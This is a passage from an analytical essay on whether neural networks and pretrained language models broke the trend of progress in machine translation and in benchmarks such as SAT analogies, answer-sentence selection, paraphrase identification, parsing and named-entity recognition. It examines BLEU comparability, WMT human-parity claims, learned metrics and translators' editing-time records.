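A single mismatched comparison can therefore create or hide a year or more of progress. Google's 2016 result may have this problem, because the phrase-based score of 20.7 came from an earlier paper, and Post could not tell from Google's paper whether its scores took account of capital letters. The test set also has two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. If processing shifted the gap by 0.8 points in either direction, as it could in Post's English-to-German example, Google's single network was between 0.4 and 3.5 years early, rather than between 1.0 and 2.6.

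The Edinburgh series is more reliable, since one researcher compared the systems on one test set. The high score of 35.0 on Google's test set in 2018 is also fairly reliable. It was 9 points above the old trend line, and an error of one point in either direction would not change that gap much.

Mismatched scoring biases a series of benchmark records upward, because when two equally good systems use different processing, the one with the more generous scoring method sets the record. This can add a point or two when a new translation method brings in new teams with new tools. It cannot produce a lasting change of slope, because switching to a given scoring method raises a system's scores only once.

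Significance tests became less common at the same time. The usual test draws random samples of the test sentences, perhaps a thousand times, and counts how often each system scores higher. Marie and colleagues found that 65% of the 2011 papers they examined used a significance test, the highest share of any year, and that the share fell sharply from 2016. A researcher who copies another system's score cannot run the test, because it requires that system's translations.

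Even a large gain in BLEU does not remove the need for a statistical significance test. Marie and colleagues replaced one sentence in a Japanese-to-English system's output with the same word repeated 10,000 times. BLEU fell by 6.8 points, but the test correctly found no significant difference, because that one sentence had caused the whole drop.

A significant BLEU difference can still be misleading. In the same Japanese-to-English contest, one system led another by a significant 1.1 BLEU, or about a year's progress. But the other system scored slightly higher on chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words, and the human judges ranked it first.

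Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a program that downloads the standard references, processes the text in a fixed way and prints the settings with the score. It makes later scores comparable if researchers use it, but it cannot correct older results if only the score survives. The evidence on neural translation therefore became less reliable in the years when neural systems overtook conventional ones.

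### When machines approach the human score

Human ratings have a different weakness. They leave little room to record progress once machines score close to humans. Suppose the gap between machine and human translators on a 100-point scale halves every two years, from 8 points to 4, then 2, then 1. If judges' average ratings are typically off by 1.5 points, the first halving is easy to see, but the third is a change of only 1 point and can't be reliably distinguished from rating error. A chart of the ratings would then seem to show progress stopping, even though the gap was still halving every two years.

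In March 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its neural system matched professional translators on news from WMT17 and clearly beat non-professionals recruited online (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018, *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*). Parity here means that judges' ratings of the system's translations and the professionals' do not differ significantly. It is therefore easier to achieve on a test that is bad at detecting differences, just as it is easier to find no break in a short benchmark series.

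Two groups soon argued that the test was bad at detecting differences. Some of the Chinese sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found in *Attaining the Unattainable?* that the machine had not reached parity on text originally written in Chinese. They also found that professional translators agreed with one another more than non-experts did, and were better at telling human translations from machine ones.

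The other group objected to judging one sentence at a time. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, found that judges preferred the human translation more strongly when they saw whole documents. For example, a system that translates each sentence separately may translate the same name in two ways, which nobody can notice from a single sentence. The dispute resumed after WMT 2019, when *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) re-examined claims that some systems had matched or surpassed human translators.

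I find the critics convincing, because both objections concern errors that a reader of the news would care about. If they are right, sentence-by-sentence ratings distorted the record in two ways. They made machines look closer to human translators in 2018 than they were, which exaggerates how much neural systems had improved in their first years. They also left too little room for later improvements to show, so progress would seem to slow down after 2018 even if it did not. The organisers of WMT now look for harder texts, and gave their 2025 findings the subtitle "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets". Harder texts leave more room for improvements to show, but each change in difficulty makes scores harder to compare across years.

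### Six years of Google Translate

A series that uses the same sentences throughout avoids that interruption. *Evaluating Automatic Metrics with Incremental Machine Translation Systems* (Wu, Cohen and Sennrich, 2024) uses translations of 1,371 sentences, mostly news, collected from Google Translate every week from May 2018 to March 2024. It analyses roughly monthly versions in the 12 directions between English, German, Italian and Chinese. The series begins about a year and a half after Google switched to neural translation, so it cannot show whether that switch was a break, and is more useful for testing the measures.

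The researchers assumed that newer versions were better, because companies usually have people compare a new version with the old one before releasing it. For pairs of versions less than a year apart, they checked how often each measure gave the newer one a higher score. They tested BLEU and learned metrics such as COMET, a neural network trained to predict how people would rate a translation.

| Share of pairs in which the newer version scored higher | All directions | Into English | From English | Into German |
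|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 73.9% | 66.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| BLEU | 68.2% | 71.7% | 57.3% | 56.3% |

For translation into German, BLEU was barely better than chance at detecting up to a year of Google's improvements, while COMET-22 did much better. This is a problem because the best record of the change to neural translation uses BLEU scores for translation into German. The result may not apply fully to 2016, because the steps between systems were larger then and, in most translation directions, the measures became less accurate as translations improved. Still, the result is a good reason not to read much into BLEU's slow rise in German after 2018.

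Scores generally rose on all the measures, sometimes in steps. We can't tell from this whether translation was improving faster than before 2016, because the series doesn't cover an earlier period and is based on the assumption that the system improved.

The team had to leave out Spanish because the professionals who wrote the reference translations seem to have used Google Translate. About a quarter of their translations were identical to the output of early versions. The earliest English-to-Spanish version therefore scored almost perfectly, and later versions scored much lower because their wording differed more from the early output.

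### Learned metrics and language models as judges

COMET's better results in German are a reason to rescore the whole history of machine translation with learned metrics, but COMET-22's scores for phrase-based translations from 2010 might be less reliable. It was trained on human ratings of WMT entries from 2017 to 2020, when neural systems had already taken over. Nobody could tell in advance whether its scores for the older translations would be too high or too low.

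The direction of the error is easier to predict for recent systems. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that developers had optimised some entries for the metrics the organisers used, in training or by choosing among several translations. Such a system can score higher without translating better, as Google's system did when extra training raised its BLEU score but not its human ratings. A chart of learned scores would then exaggerate recent progress.

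The organisers also had two general-purpose language models, GPT-4.1 and Command A, rate translations in all 30 language pairs. Combining several measures protects against a flaw that only one of them has, but learned metrics tend to agree with one another, and developers may have optimised for language-model judges too. The organisers also scored whole paragraphs, although researchers had established the reliability of these measures mostly on single sentences. The organisers concluded that human evaluation remained indispensable.

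Human judgement has limits of its own. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that marking translation quality challenges people and models alike. One way to combine them is prediction-powered evaluation, the subject of *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026). In its simplest form, a metric scores every sentence and people rate a random sample:

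estimated quality = average metric score on all sentences + average of (human rating − metric score) on the sample

If the metric gives a system 3 points too many on average, the second term subtracts about 3 points. This corrects for developers optimising for the metric, provided that people rate a fresh sample for every system. The raters' own mistakes remain, so careless rating or judging sentences out of context would still hide differences near the human score.

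### The time translators spend on corrections

*This Is the Speed at Which We Are Approaching Singularity in AI*, from the translation company Translated, describes how the company measured the time per word that professional translators took to check and correct machine output. This measure needs neither reference translations nor judges. The data cover 2 billion edits by 136,000 translators in six languages. According to The Next Web (2023), the average fell from about 3.5 seconds a word in 2015 to 2 seconds in January 2023, or by about 0.2 seconds a year.

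Translated sells its own translation system and presents the record as a sign that AI is approaching human ability, so it has an interest in showing steady progress. But it expected editing time to drop with each new kind of system, and instead found an almost straight line since 2014. The translators used Google's statistical system in 2015 and 2016, then Google's neural system, and from 2018 increasingly Translated's own.

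If neural translation had reduced editing time by 23%, as it reduced edits in the study by Bentivogli and colleagues, the average would have fallen by about 0.8 seconds, as much as it usually falls in four years. Translated suggests that the line is smooth because translators could upgrade when they liked, but that would not completely hide such a large gain. If they had all switched gradually over two years, editing time would have fallen by 0.6 seconds a year in that period, three times the usual rate.

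Editing time may not fall as much as the number of edits, since translators still have to read every sentence. Translated's data could also hide a break because the company left out every sentence that translators did not change, and a better system produces more of those.

For example, suppose that 80 sentences out of 100 need corrections, at an average of 3.5 seconds a word. A new system then translates 20 of the easier ones perfectly, which used to take 1.5 seconds a word. If all the sentences are the same length, the average for the remaining 60 is

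(80 × 3.5 − 20 × 1.5) / 60 = 4.2 seconds a word

The measured time goes up even though the translators have less work. Phrase, another translation software company, found a similar effect in its own data. In *98*, its blog post about editing speed, the average improves from 4.8 to 3.6 seconds only when it includes sentences the translators left unchanged.

Translators' choices may also make progress look slower. Translated's *The march towards AI singularity and why it matters* explains that translators used machine translation only when it was useful. As systems improved, translators may have started using them for harder texts, which would take longer to correct.

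The straight line is therefore some, but not strong, evidence against a large, sudden saving in translators' time around 2016 and 2017. The line is straight only when editing time is plotted in seconds. A fall of 0.2 seconds a year is 6% of the 2015 figure and 10% of the 2023 figure, so the percentage decline was faster by the end. The data also cover only two or three years before Google's neural system, which is too short a period to show whether the slope changed when that system arrived.

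## Did general language models bring a second break in translation?

Translated's record of editing time stops in January 2023, just as a second changeover was beginning. The neural systems that took over in 2016 could only translate, but by 2025 the leaders of the WMT competition were general language models such as Google's Gemini and OpenAI's GPT, which can also write, summarise and program.

A dedicated translation network learns from translated sentence pairs, including back-translated ones. A general language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text in many languages, a stage called pretraining, and then learns to follow instructions. Most of that text has no translation, so this approach should help most with languages that have plenty of text but few translations.

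General models can also read a whole document before translating it, whereas dedicated networks usually translated one sentence at a time. In the 2025 competition, the organisers gave each general model entire documents and required it to keep the paragraph breaks (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). GPT-4.1 kept the breaks for 97% of the material and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 95%, but Claude 4 did so for only 68% and the small model Llama 3.1 8B for 27%. When a model failed, the organisers gave it the paragraphs separately, so the weaker models often translated with little more context than older systems had.

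### The second changeover

The titles of the competition's yearly findings give a rough chronology. The 2022 title doesn't mention large language models (LLMs). The 2023 subtitle was "LLMs Are Here but Not Quite There Yet", and the 2024 subtitle was "The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet". In 2024 the organisers collected translations from eight language models and four online services in 11 language pairs (Kocmi, 2024, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). One entry that year used a single small language model for all 11 pairs (*IKUN for WMT24 General MT Task*, 2024). On automatic scores, a version of it came first in six of them among systems that followed the competition's restrictions on models and data.

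By 2025, nearly all of the 36 competing teams used language models. Charles University in Prague also entered two small translation networks that it had trained from scratch, but neither reached the human evaluation.

Most teams took a general model and retrained it for translation, which blurs the line between general and dedicated systems. *North Small Translate* (Kocmi, Bérard and colleagues, 2026) describes how the AI company Cohere made such a system from its general model Command A+. Only the first of five rounds of retraining used human translations. The later rounds used mostly translations that other models had written or corrected and a further model had checked. After the first round, the system translated more than 90% of the training documents without a major error, so the researchers discarded the easy ones. Its score on the 2025 test, which a language model graded, rose from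 71.3 after the first round to 81.8 after the last.

### General and retrained models in 2025

The 2025 judges marked each error in a translation as minor or major and then rated the passage from 0 to 100, a method called Error Span Annotation. The table gives the average ratings for translation out of English. The online service, which the organisers call Online-B, reached the human evaluation in only six language pairs.

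| From English to | Human translation | Best general model | Best retrained model | Online service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 82.1 | 86.9 | 88.4 | – |
| Czech | 84.5 | 88.7 | 87.1 | – |
| Italian | – | 79.4 | 79.4 | – |
| Japanese | 89.2 | 85.8 | 85.7 | 78.0 |
| Russian | 70.5 | 83.4 | 80.2 | – |
| Ukrainian | 87.3 | 90.3 | 90.0 | – |
| Serbian | 88.7 | 94.2 | 92.2 | 90.6 |
| Estonian | 83.1 | 78.8 | 72.6 | 60.2 |
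| Icelandic | 87.5 | 77.6 | 63.2 | 51.8 |
| Bhojpuri | 92.6 | 94.9 | 91.1 | 67.2 |
| Egyptian Arabic | 78.5 | 77.0 | 34.6 | 1.7 |
| Maasai | 9.6 | 9.8 | 4.8 | – |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the top group of machine systems in 14 of the 16 language pairs that people judged. The exceptions were Egyptian Arabic, where GPT-4.1 won, and Chinese, where Algharb, a retrained model, won.

General and retrained models scored nearly the same in languages with a lot of training text. The best general model led by an average of 1 point across the first six rows of the table and the Czech-to-German and Czech-to-Ukrainian pairs. Among languages with little training text, the lead was 6.2 points in Estonian and 14.4 in Icelandic, but only 3.8 in Bhojpuri, a language of northern India and Nepal.

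These margins are between models of very different size and cost. Algharb has 14 billion parameters, and Shy-hunyuan-MT, the best retrained model in several language pairs, has 7 billion. Gemini reasons in writing before it answers. Its translations of the main test cost about $251, eight times as much as GPT-4.1's, and the organisers could not tell how much the extra reasoning had helped.

Cohere's entries allow a better comparison, because judges rated its model Command A both as a general model and after retraining for translation. In five language pairs where both versions produced usable translations, the retrained version, which also used extra steps to choose and improve its translations, scored an average of 2.4 points higher. The differences ranged from a gain of 6.2 points in English-to-Czech translation to a loss of 1.2 in Czech-to-German. For Egyptian Arabic, the score fell from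 74.0 to 34.6 after retraining, probably because the retrained model wrote standard Arabic instead of the Egyptian dialect, a common fault among the entries.

Specialising in translation therefore still helped in most of these pairs, and general models seem to have won because they were larger and had learned from more text. Comparing the two kinds of system can't show whether quality jumped, though, because both came from the same change. To measure the effect of that change, we need to compare them with the networks they replaced.

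### Looking for a fixed point between the years

Comparing new models with older ones on an old test, such as the 2014 English-to-German set on which scores levelled off in 2018, may be misleading. WMT publishes its source texts and reference translations, so they may be in the training data of a language model pretrained on later web pages. A score above the old record might then reflect only memorisation. The 2025 organisers reduced this risk by choosing mostly new texts, including news from February 2025 and social media posts from March and April. This makes the 2025 ranking more trustworthy, but the scores can't be compared with those from earlier years.

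Testing an old system on a new test avoids the problem, and the 2025 results include one such case. NLLB, which Meta released in 2022, is a dedicated translation network covering 200 languages. Judges rated it alongside the newer systems in three language pairs. The table applies the AI Impacts formula, using as the past rate the 2 points a year between 2007 and 2012 that Graham and colleagues measured.

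| From English to | NLLB (2022) | Best system (2025) | Gain | Years early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bhojpuri | 75.6 | 94.9 | 19.3 | 7 |
| Serbian | 53.5 | 94.2 | 40.7 | 17 |
| Icelandic | 24.1 | 77.6 | 53.5 | 24 |

These results are not credible measures of a break, though two of them would be substantial jumps. The formula requires the best score of 2022, and NLLB was probably far from the best system for Serbian or Icelandic. The version in the competition has 3.3 billion connections shared among all its languages. If the best Serbian system of 2022 would have scored 80 on this test, the 2025 result would be only 4 years early.

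The past rate is no more reliable, because it comes from different languages and a different rating method and was already ten years old when NLLB appeared. If the rate were 4 points a year, even the Icelandic result would be 10 years early instead of 24.

The online service is a fairer comparison than NLLB in one respect, since the organisers collected its translations in 2025. The best general model beat it by 18.6 points in Estonian, 25.8 in Icelandic and 27.7 in Bhojpuri, but by only 3.6 in Serbian. An outdated baseline cannot explain the three larger leads, which are reasonable evidence that language models brought a large improvement in some languages with little translated text.

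They don't show how suddenly the improvement came. General models had competed since 2023 and may have pulled ahead over several years. Comparisons with the online service don't show what happened in those years either. The organisers also used the name Online-B in 2016, but even if it has always referred to the same company, that company could have changed its system at any time.

There is therefore no sound way to calculate how many years early the second changeover came. General models took first place in most language pairs, but that does not show that quality jumped. It may have jumped in Estonian, Icelandic and Bhojpuri. For the languages with the most text, there is too little evidence to say whether progress sped up, slowed down or continued at the same pace.

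### New tests and new judging

WMT also changed its own methods almost every year during the changeover, for good reasons.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language pairs for human judging | 11 | 16 | up to 20 |
| Judging method | Error Span Annotation | The same, except in two pairs | Several translations compared at once |
| Texts | No selection for difficulty | Difficult documents preferred | Added instructions on how to translate |
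| Systems judged | Chosen by automatic scores | Chosen by automatic scores, about 18 per pair | All, with fewer samples from weak systems |

The 2024 test had become so easy that it left almost no room for a jump in scores. *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025) shows that the best system for each language almost always scored between 90 and 100, and that the top systems for Spanish made hardly any errors.

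In response, the organisers used a program that predicts how hard a text is to translate, and kept the hardest documents in news, speech and social media. In 2025 the best machine system averaged 90 or more in only five of the 14 language pairs that used Error Span Annotation. Because the texts were chosen to be harder, putting the two years on one chart could misleadingly suggest that translation had got worse, as Constantin's Arabic figures once seemed to show.

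Selecting hard texts may have lowered the scores for other kinds of text relative to fiction. The organisers had too few stories to choose only the hard ones, and fiction received the highest scores of any kind of text. Excluding Maasai, the top entry translating from English averaged about 94 on fiction and 83 on speech. Mistakes in the automatic transcripts that many speech entries relied on also contributed to this difference. Scoring translations by marking their errors may also give too much credit to translations of fiction that are correct but dull.

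A second selection affects the margins between systems. People judged only half of the 2025 test, and the organisers picked the passages on which the systems' translations differed most. This saves money, because judging near-identical translations reveals little, but it also widens the margins. A 5-point lead in 2025 might have been smaller on a random sample of the same documents. Margins are therefore hard to compare with those from earlier years, even though they don't depend on the scores having the same zero point.

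The 2026 competition changed what counts as a good translation. In Kocmi (2026), *WMT26 General MT shared task*, the organisers announced that the texts would come with extra instructions, and WMT warned that failing to follow them would count as an error. The change is realistic, since customers may well want a formal tone or particular terms. It also gives general language models an advantage over older networks that cannot read instructions. If the gap between them grows in 2026, the new task will be part of the reason.

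Judges in 2026 also see several translations together, a method described in *Contrastive ESA* (2026). This makes it easier to tell good systems apart, but a translation's score may depend on the other translations shown with it.

Agreement between human judges also varies by language within a single year. In 2025 the correlation between judges who rated the same passages (1 would be perfect agreement) ranged from 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic to 0.23 for Chinese and 0.17 for Maasai. The winning margins in Chinese and Japanese were under 2 points, so the order of the leading systems in those languages deserves little weight.

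### Measures that favour some systems

*Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* warned that its automatic scores might favour systems that produce several translations and use an automatic measure to choose among them. The human results suggest that training a system on such measures can have a similar effect. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first on the organisers' automatic measures in every language pair except the one involving Bhojpuri, but human judges scored it highest among machine systems in only one pair, English to Korean. Its developers had trained it using two kinds of automatic judge, and the organisers' ranking used versions of both.

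Automatic scores and human ratings differed most for Egyptian Arabic. Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on automatic measures, but human judges gave it 3.2 out of 100. Most of these measures cannot detect whether a translation is in the right dialect, so fluent standard Arabic can score well.

Cohere's figures show that whether language models appear far ahead of older services can also depend on the measure and the test. The company scored several systems on the 2026 texts with a language model as judge, and on an expanded version of the 2024 texts with xCOMET, a learned metric related to COMET.

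| System | 2026 texts, language model as judge | 2024 texts, xCOMET |
|---|---|---|
| North Small Translate (retrained) | 83.6 | 80.6 |
| DeepL NextGen | 81.4 | 81.8 |
| Command A+ (general) | 76.5 | 81.0 |
| Google Translate | 68.2 | 80.8 |
| Command A Translate (retrained, 2025) | 70.0 | 76.9 |

Google Translate is more than 15 points behind Cohere's new system in the first column but slightly ahead in the second. The older texts may be too easy to reveal a difference between the systems, or xCOMET may miss differences that matter to people. The language model's scores may also be biased towards Cohere's system, which learned partly from a language model's ratings.

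The same figures include Cohere's retrained models from 2025 and 2026. The newer one scored 13.6 points higher on the first test and 3.7 points higher on the second. These gains do not show whether the pace of progress has changed, because there is no earlier rate on either measure to compare them with. The figures also come from a company that sells translation, and the paper discloses that its lead author helps to organise WMT.

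### Translation quality in 2026

On difficult texts, the best systems now often match or beat the translations that WMT buys from professional agencies. In 2025, at least one system matched or beat the human translation in 10 of the 15 language pairs that had one. The human translations were clearly better in the other five, which were English to Estonian, Icelandic, Japanese and Egyptian Arabic, and Japanese to Chinese.

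Those agency translations varied in quality, so they are not a fixed standard. The Russian one scored only 70.5, below nine machine systems, while the Icelandic one scored almost 10 points above the best machine. Kocmi and colleagues point out that agency translations are not checked as carefully as a published novel or a sworn legal translation. In Maasai, Gemini scored slightly higher than the human translator, but its score was only 9.8 out of 100, a level the organisers regard as largely unusable. Some systems produced Swahili instead, an unrelated language that many Maasai people also speak.

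A translation researcher re-annotated 40 Serbian documents because the official judges had missed some invented words, marked correct passages as wrong and sometimes penalised whole passages for using the Latin alphabet. In the new annotations, Gemini still had higher scores and fewer errors than the human translation. But the human translation had somewhat more text that departed from the English wording and sounded completely natural, about 4.2% of words compared with 3.5% for Gemini.

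More recent human judgements agree about accuracy. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) reports that machine systems surpassed the human reference on measures of accuracy. It also finds that the ranking of systems depends on how they are judged, because a single score has to favour some qualities of a translation over others. For example, a system can score highest on accuracy while people prefer another translation for its style.

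Even the leading systems still make errors. In special tests at the 2025 competition, systems had trouble with unusual spelling and slang, specialist terms, and grammatical gender in some languages. Speech is still difficult to translate when the transcript is wrong.

The 2026 results suggest that people can still improve machine translations. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked that year's systems with an automatic judge. Machine translations corrected by people had the best average rank, 1.3, ahead of GPT 5.5 and every other machine entry, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. The researchers leave open whether the corrected translations are really that much better or the judge is biased toward polished text.

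The result also complicates future comparisons with human translators. WMT (2026) told developers of automatic measures that any reference translations for 2026 would be machine output, either corrected by people or selected and checked by a program. A system whose output is worse than such a reference may still produce better translations than the agency translations of earlier years.

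## Did deep learning break the trend on other language tasks?

Outside translation, researchers often used the same test set for a decade or more, so progress is easier to track. Constantin concluded from results on three such test sets that deep learning did not break the trend. The tasks were solving word analogies from a college entrance exam, choosing the sentence that answers a question, and recognising paraphrases.

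Christopher Manning, a leading specialist at Stanford, had a similar impression. In a December 2015 essay, which Nautilus reprinted as *Last Words* (2017), he wrote that deep learning had brought only modest gains on higher-level language tasks, compared with sudden error reductions of 25% or 50% in speech and image recognition. Like Constantin, he suspected that such large gains might be possible only with signals such as sound and images. He credited most of the progress in language to word vectors, which are lists of numbers that give similar words similar values, rather than to networks with many layers.

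### Constantin's three tests

The analogy questions come from the SAT, the American college entrance exam. One of them asks which pair of words is related in the same way as "mason" and "stone". The correct answer is carpenter and wood, and the other choices are teacher and chalk, soldier and gun, photograph and camera, and book and word. There are 374 questions with five choices each, so guessing scores 20% on average.

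The leading method in 2016 was Latent Relational Analysis, which uses no neural network. As *Similarity of Semantic Relations* explains, the program searches a large collection of text for the phrases that connect two words and counts them. It smooths the counts, repeats the search with synonyms, and picks the answer whose pattern of counts is closest to that of the original pair. For example, "cuts" might often connect "mason" to "stone" and "carpenter" to "wood".

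*Human-Level Performance on Word Analogy Questions by Latent Relational Analysis* (Turney, 2004) already compared this method with people. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body, lists published results in *SAT Analogy Questions (State of the art)*, which gives the method 56.1%, against 57.0% for the average college applicant. ConceptNet equalled the method's score in 2017, but no system on the list has beaten it. The record had been flat for about 12 years when Constantin wrote, although she described a roughly linear rise up to that time.

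Neural word vectors did worse on the same questions. *BERT is to NLP what AlexNet is to CV* (Ushio, Espinosa-Anke and colleagues, 2021) tested several kinds. The widely used word2vec scored 42.8%, and the best, FastText, scored 49.7%.

In the question-answering test, a program receives a question and a set of candidate sentences, and must rank the sentences that contain the answer above the rest. For "Who wrote *Hamlet*?", "Shakespeare finished *Hamlet* around 1600" should rank above "*Hamlet* is set in Denmark". The usual score is mean average precision (MAP), which is the mean of the average precision for each question. Average precision is calculated by taking the precision at each position where a correct sentence appears and averaging those values. If the correct sentences are in first and fourth place, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4) / 2 = 0.75.

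Neural systems led this test by 2016. According to ACL's *Question Answering (State of the art)*, the best non-neural system scored 0.709 in 2013, the first neural system scored 0.711 in 2014, and the best neural system scored 0.780 in 2016. Constantin was right that scores did not jump when neural systems arrived.

Paraphrase identification asks whether two sentences mean the same thing. In one pair, the first sentence says that Amrozi accused his brother, "whom he called 'the witness'", of distorting his evidence. The second says the same in a different order, so the correct answer is yes. The test has 1,725 pairs, and results usually include an F score, which combines precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true paraphrases found):

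F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

About two-thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, so a program that always answers yes scores 79.9. All recorded results up to 2016 are within about six points of that score.

The leading method for paraphrase identification in 2016 was a non-neural matrix factorisation method from 2013, which scored 85.9. It compresses a large table of word counts into a smaller one and gives more weight to the words that best distinguish paraphrases. In ACL's *Paraphrase Identification (State of the art)*, the best neural system is from 2015 and scored 85.3. A neural network had briefly held the top score in 2011, but it led a 2006 system by only 0.6 points. The 2013 method came 8 years ahead of the trend, the largest departure from the trend in this record.

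### How many years early were the neural results?

The question-answering record is the best of the three for the AI Impacts calculation, because its scores were rising before neural methods arrived and it continues well after Constantin wrote. The table takes the highest score in each year and uses the average rate since 2004 as the past rate. Negative figures mean that a result came later than expected. The last column uses the logarithm of the error, which is the gap between the score and a perfect MAP of 1.

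| Year | Record system | MAP | Years early, plain score | Years early, log error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | First neural system | 0.711 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| 2015 | Convolutional network | 0.762 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 2016 | Convolutional network trained to rank | 0.780 | −0.4 | 0.0 |
| 2018 | The same, with question types added | 0.836 | −0.1 | 1.6 |
| 2019 | Recurrent network with question types | 0.852 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
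| 2020 | RoBERTa, a pretrained network | 0.950 | 2.4 | 10.9 |

For the last row, the error fell from 0.581 in 2004 to 0.148 in 2019. It therefore halved 1.97 times in 15 years, or 0.132 times a year. RoBERTa cut it from 0.148 to 0.050, which is another 1.57 halvings:

1.57 / 0.132 − 1 = 10.9 years early

This would be a substantial jump by AI Impacts' standard. The log scale is also more reasonable here, because a straight line through the plain scores from 2004 to 2013 would reach a perfect score of 1 in about 2022.

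Still, the figure is only just above ten years, and small changes could bring it below ten. The test has 100 questions, so if RoBERTa had completely failed one more, its score would have been 0.01 lower and it would have been 8.9 years early. Using the neural systems of 2014 to 2019 to calculate the past rate gives 7.1 years, because they had improved faster than the older systems.

The gain also took longer than it appears to in the table. Some researchers use a "clean" version of the test, which leaves out questions whose candidates are all correct or all incorrect. Scores on the two versions are not comparable, but the clean version has results from 2019 that the other lacks. The best score on the clean version was 0.865 in 2018. In 2019 a system built on BERT, an earlier pretrained network, reached 0.914, and one built on RoBERTa reached 0.943 after extra training on another set of questions.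 The jump in 2020 is partly due to infrequent measurement.

Neural networks without this kind of pretraining barely changed the trend. In 2019, the record was 2.8 years ahead of the pre-neural trend line on the log scale and 1.6 years behind it on the plain scale. In 2020, it was 16 years ahead on the log scale.

Constantin noticed one earlier jump in this record, around 2006. The score rose from 0.427 in 2005 to 0.603 in 2007, which is 20 years earlier than expected from the past rate on the plain scale. But that rate is weak evidence of how fast the field had been moving, because it comes from two scores, for methods from 2004 and 2005, that both appear in the same 2007 paper as the new record.

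### Parsing and recognising names

Two other tests have long records from before neural networks. A parser divides a sentence into nested phrases. In "the minister left the meeting", it should find the noun phrase "the minister" and the verb phrase "left the meeting", which contains the noun phrase "the meeting". Since the 1990s, researchers have tested parsers on the same Wall Street Journal sentences and given each parser an F score for the phrases it finds.

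Eugene Charniak's parser scored 89.5 in 2000, and by 2012 the best non-neural parsers had reached about 92.5. In 2017 Fried, Stern and Klein reported a score of 94.7 after combining several neural networks and training them on extra text that other parsers had analysed. Neural methods had removed about 29% of the errors left by the best non-neural parsers before pretrained language models arrived.

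Named-entity recognition means finding names in text and labelling each one as a person, place, organisation or something else. The standard test comes from the CoNLL-2003 contest, which used Reuters news stories. The winner scored 88.8. A non-neural system that also linked names to an encyclopedia reached 91.2 in 2015, and a neural network reached 91.6 the next year. The neural network's gain was an ordinary step, equal to about two years of progress on the log-error scale.

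The table shows all five records. The second column of scores leaves out systems that use a pretrained language model, which had already appeared in named-entity recognition in 2017.

| Task and measure | Best non-neural | Best neural before 2018 | First with a pretrained language model | Highest later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies, % correct | 56.1 (2004) | 49.7 (FastText) | 53.7 to 65.2 (GPT-3, 2020) | 79.6 (GPT-4, 2023) |
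| Answer sentences, MAP | 0.709 (2013) | 0.780 (2016) | 0.950 (RoBERTa, 2020) | 0.950 (2020) |
| Paraphrases, F | 85.9 (2013) | 85.3 (2015) | 84.9 (ELMo, 2018) | at least 93.4 (ALBERT, 2019) |
| Parsing, F | about 92.5 (2012) | 94.7 (2017) | 95.1 (ELMo, 2018) | 96.4 (2020) |
| Named entities, F | 91.2 (2015) | 91.6 (2016) | 91.9 (2017) | 94.6 (2021) |

Counting how many times the error halved makes the tasks easier to compare:

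| Task | Halvings from best non-neural to best neural before 2018 | Halvings from then to the highest later score |
|---|---|---|
| SAT analogies | None | 1.1 |
| Answer sentences | 0.4 | 2.1 |
| Paraphrases | None | 1.1 |
| Parsing | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Named entities | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Constantin's conclusion holds up well for the period up to 2016. By then, neural methods had either failed to take the lead or taken it while improving results at roughly the usual pace, with parsing the most likely exception. But on every task, the larger improvement came later. By 2020, her finding that progress on language tasks had not broken from its trend was out of date, and so was the contrast with sensory tasks that she had tried to explain.

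### Was it pretraining?

The timing suggests that the break came with the pretrained language models of 2018, not with neural networks in general. Three of these models changed the field. ELMo has two recurrent networks, one that predicts each next word and one that predicts each previous word. Other systems use its internal states as word vectors, so a word like "bank" gets a different vector in each sentence. GPT is a transformer trained first to predict the next word and then to do a particular task. BERT is also a transformer, but it learns to fill in hidden words using the words on both sides.

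Learning from unlabelled text predates these models. Word vectors are also learned this way, and Manning had credited them with most of the gains up to 2015. But word vectors gave a network information only about separate words. The newer models also supplied information, learned in training, about how words combine, so the system for a particular task no longer had to learn that from a few thousand labelled examples.

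Jacob Devlin, who had led the 2014 work on neural parts in conventional translation systems, was also the lead author of the paper that introduced BERT. The paper reported gains on 11 tasks. The figures below compare its largest model with the previous best results.

| Task | Previous best | BERT | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI) | 82.1 | 86.7 | 26% |
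| Finding answers in a passage (SQuAD 1.1) | 91.7 | 93.2 | 18% |
| The same, with some questions unanswerable (SQuAD 2.0) | 78.0 | 83.1 | 23% |
| Paraphrases | 86.0 | 89.3 | 24% |

These are close to the 25% reductions that Manning had not yet seen in language, and they came from a single paper. In paraphrase identification, the previous best was still the matrix factorisation method from 2013. BERT made a bigger improvement than that method had, but it came five years later, so on the log-error scale it was only about 6 years ahead of the trend, compared with 9 for matrix factorisation.

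The kind of pretraining mattered on this task, as well as the amount of text. ELMo and GPT were both pretrained, but they scored 84.9 and 82.3, below the 2013 method. An experiment in the BERT paper suggests that GPT did poorly because it read only from left to right. When the researchers trained a version of BERT with the same restriction, accuracy on paraphrases dropped from 86.5% to 77.5%.

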